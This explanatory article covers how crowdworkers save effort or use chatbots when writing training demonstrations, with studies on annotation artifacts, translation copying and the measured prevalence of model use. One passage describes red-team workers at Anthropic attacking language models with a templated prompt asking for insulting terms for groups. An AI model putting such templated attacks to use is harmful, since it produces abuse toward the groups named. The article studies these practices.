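# Low-effort and model-assisted writing in crowdsourced training demonstrations

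## How written demonstrations are collected and why writers save effort

A written demonstration is an answer that a person writes to a prompt so that a developer can train a language model to imitate it. In the early 2020s, OpenAI collected thousands of them to turn a model that only continued text into one that followed instructions, and other developers have since paid for their own. Some writers put in less effort than the buyer wants. Some submit a sentence when the task called for a paragraph, and some paste text from a website. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, writers can also have a chatbot produce the whole answer and submit it as their own.

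Much of the evidence on this comes from related kinds of work. Researchers have run controlled studies on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, mostly asking them to summarise texts or answer surveys. Older studies examine people who wrote examples for training and testing classifiers, and journalists have reported on commercial training-data projects. Writing a summary in four minutes for a university is a different job from working for months on contract for an AI company, so a figure for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

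### What training does with a demonstration

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer takes a model that has already trained on a mass of general text, feeds it prompts together with the demonstrated answers, and adjusts its parameters so that the tokens of those answers become more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the negative log-probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it, summed over the whole answer:

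$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the answer and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

The answer "Lima." to the prompt "What is the capital of Peru?" might split into three tokens (the word, the full stop and a marker that ends the answer). If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of 1.02. If training raises the probability of "Lima" to 0.9 and doesn't change the other two, the loss falls to 0.43.

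The sum doesn't measure whether the answer is good. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a review of how developers train models on human feedback, describes SFT as a "behaviorist" approach. A developer who wants good summaries trains on examples of good summaries and never has to define what makes one good. This is convenient because for many tasks nobody can write that definition down, but it means all the quality has to come from the examples. The formula treats a paragraph that the writer copied, or that a chatbot produced, exactly as it treats a carefully composed one.

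### Who writes them, and the case of InstructGPT

Crowdworkers usually pick up tasks one at a time and receive a fixed sum for each one the requester accepts. Contractors typically come through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages people to produce training data for AI developers, and they often work by the hour. Some developers have used their own staff, as the software company Databricks did in 2023 when its employees wrote the instruction dataset Dolly. Volunteers wrote the conversations of OpenAssistant, an open project, in the same year. Employees and volunteers aren't paid per task, so they don't earn more by working faster, but they can still get bored.

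The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described some months before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. The contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked model outputs and, for the first version, also wrote prompts.

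OpenAI chose the writers using a four-part screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Applicants also answered a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers applied soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 on the writing, then made the final choice by judgement. Only the writing test is relevant to demonstrations, and it measures what applicants can write when trying to get the job, which may differ from what they write after hundreds of prompts.

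The SFT training set held 12,725 prompts with answers. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and the other 1,430 came from OpenAI's customers. Another 1,653 prompts were used for validation. The two sets together average about 360 prompts per contractor, but contractors wrote fewer separate pieces than that. For many prompts, a contractor wrote one instruction and a handful of worked examples. The researchers then made several training items from these by sampling different sets of the examples, which caused some of the repetition in the dataset.

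The median demonstration was 18 tokens long, or about a dozen words, for contractor-written prompts and 39 tokens for customers' prompts. Such short answers aren't evidence of laziness, because a typical contractor-written prompt might ask for the sentiment of a tweet, which takes one word to answer. The model was then trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes. It overfit after the first pass, as measured by loss on held-out answers, but the researchers continued because further passes improved people's ratings of its output.

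Conditions on the project look good by industry standards. The contractors had an onboarding process, detailed instructions and a shared chat room where researchers answered questions, and they could skip prompts whose task was very unclear. In a voluntary, anonymous survey, 17 of the 19 contractors who responded agreed that the pay was fair, 18 found the work enjoyable, and six called it repetitive. Unhappy contractors may have been less likely to reply. Still, working in a small, screened team in daily contact with the people who will use the writing is very different from anonymous piecework, and later, larger collections may not offer similar conditions.

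### Four ways of saving effort

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why bread rises" and a careful answer takes four minutes. A writer can save time by giving a short answer ("Yeast makes gas, which makes the dough bigger") or by copying a passage from an encyclopedia and changing a few words. The writer can also use a template, a fixed pattern reused with small changes, and open with "There are many reasons why bread rises" after opening yesterday's answer with "There are many reasons why the sky is blue". In model-assisted writing, a language model writes all or part of the text and the writer submits it as their own.

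Model-assisted writing has no clear boundary. Someone may paste the prompt into a chatbot and submit its answer, or write a full answer and ask the chatbot to correct the grammar. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a set of experiments on survey respondents, counts both as use of a language model because the recipient cannot tell them apart. But the two practices can produce quite different content, and workers themselves consider the distinction important.

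All four behaviours are forms of satisficing, which means doing just enough for the work to pass. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". He used it to describe how people who cannot find the best option search only until they find one that meets a threshold. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. He argued that respondents satisfice more when a question is difficult, and less when they are able and motivated. In weak satisficing, respondents go through all the steps of answering but do so carelessly, while in strong satisficing they skip the thinking and give whatever answer looks reasonable.

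The idea fits paid writing well, and it shifts attention from the writer's character to the threshold for acceptance. If a reviewer accepts two sentences, a third is extra work for no extra pay.

### The arithmetic of piece rates

Let a writer receive $w$ for each accepted text and need time $t$ to write one by hand. If the collector accepts all of them, the writer earns $w/t$ per hour. A shortcut takes a smaller time $s$, and the collector rejects the result with probability $r$ and pays nothing for it. The shortcut then earns

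$$\frac{(1-r)\,w}{s}$$

per hour. The two are equal when $r = 1 - s/t$. In other words, a shortcut pays as long as the share of texts rejected stays below the share of time saved.

A writer who is paid 1 dollar per text and takes 4 minutes to write each one by hand earns 15 dollars an hour. These figures are illustrative, but similar in size to those found in studies of crowdworkers. A shortcut that saves 21.9% of the time cuts each text to just over 3 minutes and raises pay to about 19 dollars an hour. The collector would have to reject 21.9% of the texts to cancel that gain. If the writer pastes the prompt into a chatbot and finishes in a minute, the collector would have to reject three texts in four.

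| Way of writing | Minutes per text | Dollars per hour, none rejected | Dollars per hour, a quarter rejected | Break-even rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4 | 15.00 | 11.25 | – |
| Shortcut saving 21.9% | 3.12 | 19.21 | 14.40 | 21.9% |
| One-minute shortcut | 1 | 60.00 | 45.00 | 75% |

The break-even column assumes that the collector accepts everything written by hand. The pay $w$ drops out of the break-even rate, so doubling the pay per text does not make the shortcut any less attractive relative to honest work, and it doubles the shortcut's advantage in dollars per hour. The break-even rate depends on the ratio of $s$ to $t$, which varies by task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) asked people to summarise scientific abstracts because the work is laborious for a person and easy for a language model.

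We can now use a measured value for $r$, at least for academic research. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of their submissions. The researchers running the studies approved 99.6% of the submissions in which ChatGPT had helped and 99.7% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. In 60 cases with a payment decision, the workers' exchanges with ChatGPT showed that the study prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. At a rejection rate of 0.4%, the one-minute shortcut in the table earns 59.76 dollars an hour. A data vendor that employs reviewers may well reject far more than a university does.

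Sehgal and colleagues found help from ChatGPT in only about 1% of submissions, even though all of these workers used it at least weekly and using it posed almost no risk to their pay. Part of the reason is probably that much work on Prolific consists of ticking boxes, where asking a chatbot takes longer than answering. But workers who followed that calculation alone would have used ChatGPT all the time, and the size of the gap suggests that other things also influence their choice.

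### What the sum leaves out

A worker whose text is rejected can lose more than the payment for it. Xu and Malkin, like many researchers, recruited only workers with an approval rate above 98%. A worker with 100 approved tasks falls below that threshold at the third rejection and can no longer see any study that uses it. Collectors can also block workers directly. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect free text from crowdworkers, and 44 of them had noticed model-written answers. Of these 44, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers, and 13 had taken no action against anyone. These figures count researchers who had ever taken each action, so they are not rejection rates and cannot be used as values for $r$.

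Bans are easy to add to the sum. If each rejection costs the writer an average of $K$ in future earnings, on top of the unpaid text, the break-even rate becomes

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{s}{t}\right)\frac{w}{w+K}$$

With $K$ at 50 dollars, the one-minute shortcut stops being profitable at a rejection rate of 1.5%, compared with 75% before. So a weak check with a heavy penalty can in theory deter shortcuts as well as a strong check with a light one. In practice, the penalty also falls on honest writers whom the collector wrongly suspects. And workers who can open a new account, or who plan to leave the platform, have little future income to lose.

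Reputation discourages shortcuts much as a ban does, but it takes effect more slowly. Pride in the work and honesty differ because they make a shortcut less appealing even if nobody would ever detect it.

Other ways of paying change the temptation to save effort more than they remove it. A contractor on an hourly wage earns no more by writing faster, but can still log four minutes for a text that took one and spend the other three on something else, if nobody can see the difference. The contractor also risks losing ongoing work rather than just one dollar.

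Quotas put the same pressure on writers to save effort as a piece rate does. Suppose a project expects 19 texts an hour from people who need four minutes to write one well. Writing carefully, they produce 15. The shortcut that saves 21.9% of the time per text raises this to just over 19, so even careful writers have to adopt it, or something like it, to keep the job. A time limit of three minutes per text has the same effect. Under either rule, the collector pays for text that these writers could not have written well in the time allowed, and a stricter quality check would mostly catch people doing what the schedule required.

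Evidence on how pay and time affect behaviour is thin and mixed. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often on submissions that paid better or took longer, as one would expect, since more money and time are at stake. But they found no link with the number of submissions a worker made per day, although someone using a chatbot to earn more should complete more work. These findings are only correlations, and the one with time could run in either direction. Long tasks may lead people to seek help, or consulting a chatbot may make the work take longer.

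Xu and Malkin tested whether the length of a task affects how many participants use language models. They paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey and $2.50 for a ten-minute one, both equal to $15 an hour, and found that length made little difference. With 50 people in each group and few of them using language models, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The difference between platforms was much larger. For the same five-minute survey at the same pay, under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk were suspected of using language models, so pay does not explain the gap.

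### What workers say about it

In *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024) asked workers on three commercial platforms about their use of generative AI, at two points in time. Workers on Mechanical Turk reported using it much more often than those on Prolific or Clickworker, and the answers did not change between the two rounds. Most respondents said they usually worked on surveys. Together with Xu and Malkin's result, this suggests that the platforms differ in who works on them, and perhaps in what those workers consider normal.

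The fullest account of people's reasons comes from *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), which surveyed about 800 people on Prolific. The researchers promised participants that admitting to using language models would not affect their chances of joining later studies, and 34% said they had used them on open-ended questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article for Stanford's business school, reports that users most often said they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also said they turned to a chatbot when they found the instructions unclear. Janet Xu, one of the three researchers, told Zulkey that participants stop paying full attention when they are confused, frustrated or faced with too much text. This is close to Krosnick's account, in which people are tempted to save effort when a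 task is difficult and give in when their motivation is too low.

Neither of those reasons is about money. There is some evidence that people do use language models for help with wording, although they also have an obvious motive to say so, because it sounds better than wanting to finish sooner. Xu and Malkin cite interviews in which 17 participants in online studies described using the models to polish their answers more than to create them. People who are not doing piecework use generative AI too. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers through mailing lists, social media and email, without asking them to avoid it, and nine of the 155 who answered reported using it to fill in parts of the survey.

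People who avoid language models tend to give moral reasons. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who never used one cited authenticity and the validity of the research, and Xu recalled that many of them saw using one as cheating. How to balance efficiency with authenticity was also a recurring theme in interviews with five crowdworkers and four researchers for *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a project on software that would answer tasks on a worker's behalf. Five workers is a very small sample, and they were reacting to a particular prototype.

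Some workers seem to think that using an AI tool is nothing to hide. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written text, nine had learned of it because workers volunteered that they had used one.

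## Short, copied and formulaic writing by people

Paid writers took shortcuts long before they could use chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from people who wrote examples for classifiers, programs that pick a label from a fixed list, rather than from people who wrote demonstrations. Workers on the same platforms have done both kinds of job, often at a piece rate, so their writing habits are probably similar. The effects on a model may differ more, because a writing habit affects a classifier when it happens to reveal the right label, whereas a chatbot learns to reproduce the writing itself.

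### Words that give the answer away

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "neutral" if it makes it possibly true, and "contradiction" if it makes it definitely false. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In the instructions, the example caption was "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral sentence said some puppies were running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction said the pets were on a couch. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from many genres.

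Nobody should be able to do this task without seeing the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It ignored grammar and used only the words and word pairs in each sentence, but it still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34% or 35%. The difference comes from annotation artifacts, regularities in a dataset that come from how people wrote it rather than from the task.

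To find them, the researchers calculated how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

A word equally common under all three labels scores zero. If the labels are equally frequent, a word that occurs under only one of them scores log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers also added 100 to every count, which keeps very rare words from topping the list.

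Entailments often contained general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and vague amounts such as "at least". Neutral sentences added details that the caption left open ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a reason introduced by "because". Contradictions contained "no" and "nobody", as well as "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) later examined a third of SNLI in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* and found that 84% of the hypotheses with the word "sleeping" were contradictions.

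No single word explains much of the classifier's success. None of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of them, so writers must have had many different ways of writing contradictions. Length also helps the classifier, since the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Entailments seem to be shorter partly because some writers deleted a few words from the caption and submitted the rest. In 8.8% of entailments, every word came from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

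These clues also inflated the scores of systems that did see the premise. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into easy examples, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap was wider on one of the MultiNLI test sets, with 87.6% on easy examples and 64.1% on hard ones. Scores on the hard examples were still well above chance, so the systems had learned more than a list of give-away words.

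Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If a collector removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Many easy examples are also correct, such as those that infer "animal" from "dog", and the problem is that there are too many of the same kind.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted these tricks to write quickly. That is plausible, but the researchers had only the finished sentences and didn't know how long workers took to write them.

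### Measuring effort while people write

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) showed 73 people on Mechanical Turk the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and asked them to write a difficult multiple-choice question about each, with four options. They paid $4 for four questions, which they expected to take about 15 minutes. All the writers had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. The researchers collected 1,225 questions and logged the writers' keystrokes and the time they spent on each question, excluding time away from the screen.

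They then looked for six signs of low effort. Two of them, spending little time and writing little text, are proxies for satisficing. A third is listing the right answer as the first option, which writers may do because they already have it in mind before they invent the wrong ones. A fourth is taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage, which writers may do if they skim. The last two are reusing wording across questions and copying from the passage. The researchers averaged each sign over all of a writer's questions and also combined the signs into a single score.

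To check whether the signs were related to how people think, the researchers gave the writers cognitive reflection tests, in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. In one question, a carpet and a lamp cost 450 dollars together, and the carpet costs 400 dollars more than the lamp. The obvious answer is that the lamp costs 50 dollars, but it costs 25. Of the 59 writers with at least five questions, 49 took the tests. The signs had what the researchers call a medium correlation with the test results, and the combined score had the strongest correlation.

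This gives the signs only limited support, because several of them could be measured in more than one way and the researchers kept whichever version correlated best with the tests. The tests also measure a general tendency to go with one's first thought, rather than how hard someone worked on this job.

The researchers also tested whether programs could answer the questions without seeing all the material. Guessing among the four options would get 25% right. A program that never saw the passage got 42.4%, one that saw only its first and last sentences got 56.0%, and one that didn't see the question got 59.5%. Writers who showed more of the signs wrote questions that these programs found easier. The link was clearest for the position of the answer, repeated wording and copying, and weak for time and length. It was also much weaker for individual questions than for averages over a writer's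 work, so a single short question is weak evidence about its writer compared with a habit that runs through 20 questions.

The researchers also trained models on questions from the one-third of writers who showed a sign most strongly, and tested them on the other writers' questions. For comparison, they trained models on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers.

| Sign of low effort | Accuracy (%) after training on the writers who showed it most | Accuracy (%) after training on random writers |
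|---|---|---|
| Little time | 84.27 | 87.42 |
| Little text | 85.06 | 88.56 |
| Right answer typed first | 87.33 | 87.92 |
| Answer in first or last sentence | 84.78 | 88.07 |
| Same wording across questions | 86.86 | 86.64 |
| Copying from the passage | 83.75 | 86.94 |
| All signs combined | 83.40 | 86.94 |

Most of the losses are about three percentage points. Repeated wording, the sign closest to using a template, made no difference. The training sets were small, at 332 to 415 questions. When the shortcut-takers' questions are used for training, the test questions come from more careful writers and are probably harder, so part of the gap may come from a harder test rather than worse training data.

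Malaviya and colleagues read all the questions and found that those from the writers who showed the signs most were less often valid and could more often be answered by matching words with the passage. These questions also less often required a reader to combine several sentences.

The signs of shortcuts tend to appear together in the same writers. For each of the six signs, the researchers picked out the quarter of writers who showed it most. They found that 14% of writers were in that quarter for four or more signs, compared with about 4% if the signs were unrelated. It is less clear what leads writers to take shortcuts. The researchers found no link with the length of the passage, how few names it contained, or how many questions the writer had already done. But they had asked writers to stop after 32 questions, which leaves little time to get tired, so this last result can't be extended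 to someone who writes hundreds of answers for a data vendor.

### Models that learn the writer

A small group of people often writes most of a dataset. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions by 84 workers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines whether models learn these writers' habits along with the task. It covers OpenBookQA, MultiNLI and CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge.

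The researchers first told the model who had written each example. This information should be useless for answering a science question, but accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance. They then trained a model to guess the writer from the text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, and below 0.5 for those of MultiNLI.

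A model can do worse on examples from writers whose work was not in its training data. Geva and colleagues removed all the examples by five minor contributors from the training data, tested the model on those examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They did this for five different groups of writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower than on the random split for every group, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets, it was lower in about half the cases and higher in the rest.

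To test whether a drop like this just meant that the new writers' questions were harder, the researchers held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were just harder, this should barely help. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had been unfamiliar with the writer's language rather than lacking the knowledge to answer. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, which has over 400,000 examples by 380 people. Its most productive writers account for a smaller share of the total, which probably makes it less sensitive to any one writer's language.

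A prolific writer's shortcut can shape a dataset far more than the same shortcut used by someone who writes only ten examples. None of this shows that the writers were lazy, since conscientious people also have favourite phrases and topics.

### Templates for red-team prompts

In red teaming, people try to make a system misbehave so that its makers can find and fix the faults. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic hired 324 people to do this to its language models. The work is closer to chatbot training than writing inference examples is, although the workers wrote only the user's side of the conversation. All but 17 of them came from Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. The other 17 came from Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

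Some workers used the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". With ten groups of people for X and 26 letters for Y, the template would yield 260 attacks with little further thought. Ganguli and colleagues call such data low quality and attribute it to the piece rate on Mechanical Turk, but they didn't count the templated prompts. Even a few workers using templates could have done considerable harm to the dataset, since about 50 workers wrote around 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each.

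The use of a template here is fairly good evidence of low effort, because the instructions asked for creativity and the template let workers avoid it. In other settings the same text might be careful work. Software testers, for example, use templates on purpose, because changing one word at a time shows which word makes a system fail.

### Translators who pasted machine output

People were using software to do their paid writing at least a decade before ChatGPT. For *Using Mechanical Turk to Build Machine Translation Evaluation Sets*, first presented in 2010, Bloodgood and Callison-Burch (2014) paid workers 10 cents a sentence to translate 1,792 sentences from Urdu into English. They noticed that many workers were pasting the Urdu into an online translator and submitting the result, although the instructions forbade it. They checked the submissions by hand, rejected the machine translations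 they caught and blocked the workers who had submitted them.

Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2011), in *Crowdsourcing Translation*, collected two rounds of translations of the same Urdu sentences. The first round was noticeably poor, and they thought machine translation was the most likely cause. In the second round they showed the Urdu as images so that workers couldn't copy the text, and quality improved significantly. They also gave workers ten sentences at a time instead of whole documents, which may explain part of the improvement.

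This kind of copying is hard to spot from quality scores alone, because the crowdworkers scored only slightly higher than machine translation. The researchers used BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with professional versions. Professional translators scored 42.38 against one another, while the crowdworkers averaged 28.13 and a good machine system of the time scored 26.91.

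The crowdworkers' translations were much more useful for the buyer's purpose than the machine's output, though. The sentences were meant for comparing translation systems by scoring each system's output against a human reference. Zaidan and Callison-Burch scored six closely matched systems against different references. Scores based on the crowdworkers' translations tracked those based on professional translations fairly well, with a squared correlation of 0.60. The correlation fell to 0.08 when the machine's output was the reference, which made the comparison almost meaningless. The workers' translations also varied a great deal. Picking the best of four for each sentence gave a score of 43.75, as good as the professionals', and the researchers describe most of the work as conscientious despite the low pay.

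Only one of these projects measured how common the practice was. For *Beyond Counting Datasets*, Yu, Asai and colleagues (2022) hired Mechanical Turk workers to judge product reviews in several languages and tested their skills by asking them to translate one English sentence. They chose a sentence that many translation programs get wrong, which made an honest worker less likely to match a program by accident. Native speakers then compared the answers with the output of Google, Microsoft and DeepL. The study found that 33% of workers had pasted a machine translation despite the instructions, compared with 7% of those who held the platform's own language qualification.

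A 2014 study had found 10%, and Yu and colleagues take the difference to mean that the practice had spread. That is possible, but their study was a small pilot, and the drop to 7% points to another explanation. Many of the workers who pasted probably used the software because they couldn't do the task themselves, not just to save effort. Paying them more or appealing to their honesty would still not produce a good translation.

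### When the pattern has another cause

In the translation projects, researchers had direct evidence of the shortcut because they recognised a particular program's output. Usually a collector has only the text, which can be short or repetitive for innocent reasons. A prompt may need only a short answer, as in the InstructGPT data. Malaviya and colleagues point out that a person may think for a long time before typing a short question, and that someone who keeps using the same construction may have found one that works.

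Instructions can also make workers' writing formulaic. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the sample questions that the makers of 14 datasets had shown their workers. They looked for the most common pattern in each set of samples, usually the first few words of a question. On average, this pattern appeared in 72.7% of the samples and about 60% of the questions workers wrote. In one part of MC-TACO, a dataset about time, all three samples began with "How long", as did 87.6% of the questions in the test set. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the samples.

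Questions about how long things take might naturally begin with "How long", so the researchers tested the effect of samples by asking ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without samples in the instructions. "How long" opened 68% of the time questions when the students had seen samples and 38% when they hadn't. For Quoref, a dataset about who or what a passage refers to, "What is the name" rose from 8% without samples to 32% with them. The group was very small, but the effect was large, and the students understood the purpose of the data. The task explains part of the pattern and the samples explain much of the rest, without the need to assume that anyone made little effort.

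The pattern can do the same harm to a model whoever is to blame for it. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the datasets, using only the questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on test questions that followed it and 42.2 on the others. The gap was narrower for the larger models, which averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions reduced the gap to 4.0 points for the smaller models and 1.4 for the larger ones.

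The workers who wrote SNLI may also have imitated a sample. The worked example in their instructions uses "animals" and "outdoors" in the entailment, leaves out the number of dogs, and adds a purpose to make the neutral sentence. All of these patterns recur in the dataset, and Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the writers. Workers may imitate a sample to save effort, or because they believe it shows what the buyer wants.

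More recently, Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to three language models and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the captions. A classifier given only the hypotheses reached 72% accuracy on the human sentences and between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences. GPT-4, one of the three, used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in 133,629 sentences, mostly to contradict a caption. Language models don't get bored or earn anything by finishing early, so formulaic text is weak evidence that a writer was tired or unwilling. The task has certain easy solutions, and language models use them even more than people do.

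Collectors who know who wrote each demonstration can better judge the cause of a pattern by checking how many writers share it. If nearly everyone does, the likely cause is the task or the instructions. If only a few do under the same instructions, the cause is more likely those writers, though it could still be a matter of style.

Written data can still be useful despite its artifacts. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) compared ordinary writing with two methods in which software produced the sentence pairs and people only labelled them. Each method used the same amount of workers' time. Neither software-based method produced data that trained better models, and the researchers concluded that having people write the examples was still the best known option.

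## How often crowdworkers use language models

Paid writers can use chatbots as a shortcut on almost any writing task. Researchers have tried to measure the share of submissions written with a model's help, or the share of workers who use one. They can examine the text, record what workers do in the browser while they answer, or ask them. Results range from about 1% to over 80%, depending on the platform, the task and the method.

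### Medical summaries in the summer of 2023

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested how many Mechanical Turk workers were using ChatGPT about six months after its release. They borrowed a task from a 2019 study of how information gets lost when people summarise one another's summaries. Each worker read one of 16 abstracts from a medical journal and condensed it to about 100 words for one dollar. The instructions warned that the researchers would inspect some summaries by hand, but didn't mention chatbots. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries, of which 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

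Existing detectors did poorly on this kind of text. The commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers trained their own classifier. They used the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 study, which predate ChatGPT, as examples of human writing. They then gave ChatGPT the task instructions and collected 320 summaries as examples of model writing. The classifier was right 99% of the time on examples held back from training, and 97% of the time when the test summaries came from abstracts not used in training.

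The classifier estimated the probability that a model had written each new summary, and the researchers chose a threshold above which to count a summary as model-written. At a threshold of 50%, they counted 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46%. The 95% confidence interval, which reflects chance in who took part, ran from 31% to 61%. At a stricter threshold of 98%, they counted 15 summaries, or 33%, with an interval from 20% to 45%. The "33–46%" that later papers quote is the range between the results at these two thresholds. The uncertainty from the small sample is much wider, and neither interval accounts for the classifier's mistakes.

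The researchers had also logged keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier did not use. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. At the stricter threshold, the classifier flagged 15 of those 41 and none of the five that workers had typed from start to finish. The result for the typed summaries is reassuring, but five is a very small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human-written texts would still flag none out of five about one time in 20.

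Many workers pasted passages from the abstract and rearranged them, so pasting alone doesn't show that a worker used a chatbot. To distinguish these workers from chatbot users, Veselovsky and colleagues measured the longest stretch of text that each summary shared with its abstract, as a fraction of the abstract's length. In 13 of the pasted summaries this overlap was below 10%, so most of the text had come from somewhere else, and the classifier flagged 10 of the 13. A chatbot is the most likely source, though some workers may have drafted a summary in a text editor and pasted that.

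The same researchers, with colleagues at Microsoft and Prolific, repeated the task on Prolific on 3 July 2023. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* reports the results. It appeared in a journal in 2025, but its figures describe workers and chatbots from 2023. The published article covers 161 workers, who earned £9 an hour and again had no instructions about chatbots. The researchers trained a new classifier on a larger set of examples, made up of 724 human summaries and 1,440 from two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-4.

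They turned the classifier's probabilities into an estimate of prevalence in three ways:

- Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 33.3%, with an interval from 25.9% to 40.1%.
- Averaging the probabilities, after an adjustment to make them more realistic, gave 35.2% (29.8% to 40.6%). With this method, ten summaries at 30% each count as three.
- Correcting the simple count for the classifier's error rates gave 35.4% (27.8% to 43.0%).

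All three estimates start from the same classifier, so their close agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A separate program, GPTZero, provides a better check. It flagged 28.5% of the same summaries, according to an earlier version of the paper.

Workers pasted text in 53% of summaries, compared with 89% on Mechanical Turk. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries with pasted text and 9% of the others. Some of that 9% may be chatbot answers that workers retyped, and some could be classifier error.

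### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier can miss model-written texts and wrongly flag human-written ones (false positives). Researchers who know both error rates can estimate the true share of model-written texts from the share flagged.

Let $\pi$ be the true share of model-written texts. The classifier flags a fraction $t$ of these (the true positive rate) and a fraction $f$ of the human-written ones (the false positive rate). The total share flagged, $q$, is the sum of the two groups:

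$$q = \pi t + (1-\pi) f = f + \pi (t - f)$$

Subtracting $f$ and dividing by $t - f$ gives the true share:

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose a classifier flags 33.3% of the texts, with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 70%. The true share of model-written texts is then (0.333 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 43.5%. The flagged share is too low because the classifier's false negatives outnumber its false positives. With other error rates, the flagged share can be too high, as the following table shows for the same 33.3%.

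| False positive rate | True share if the classifier catches 97% of model-written texts | True share if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.6% | 46.8% |
| 5% | 30.8% | 43.5% |
| 15% | 22.3% | 33.3% |

In the bottom right cell the two kinds of error cancel out, and the raw count happens to be correct.

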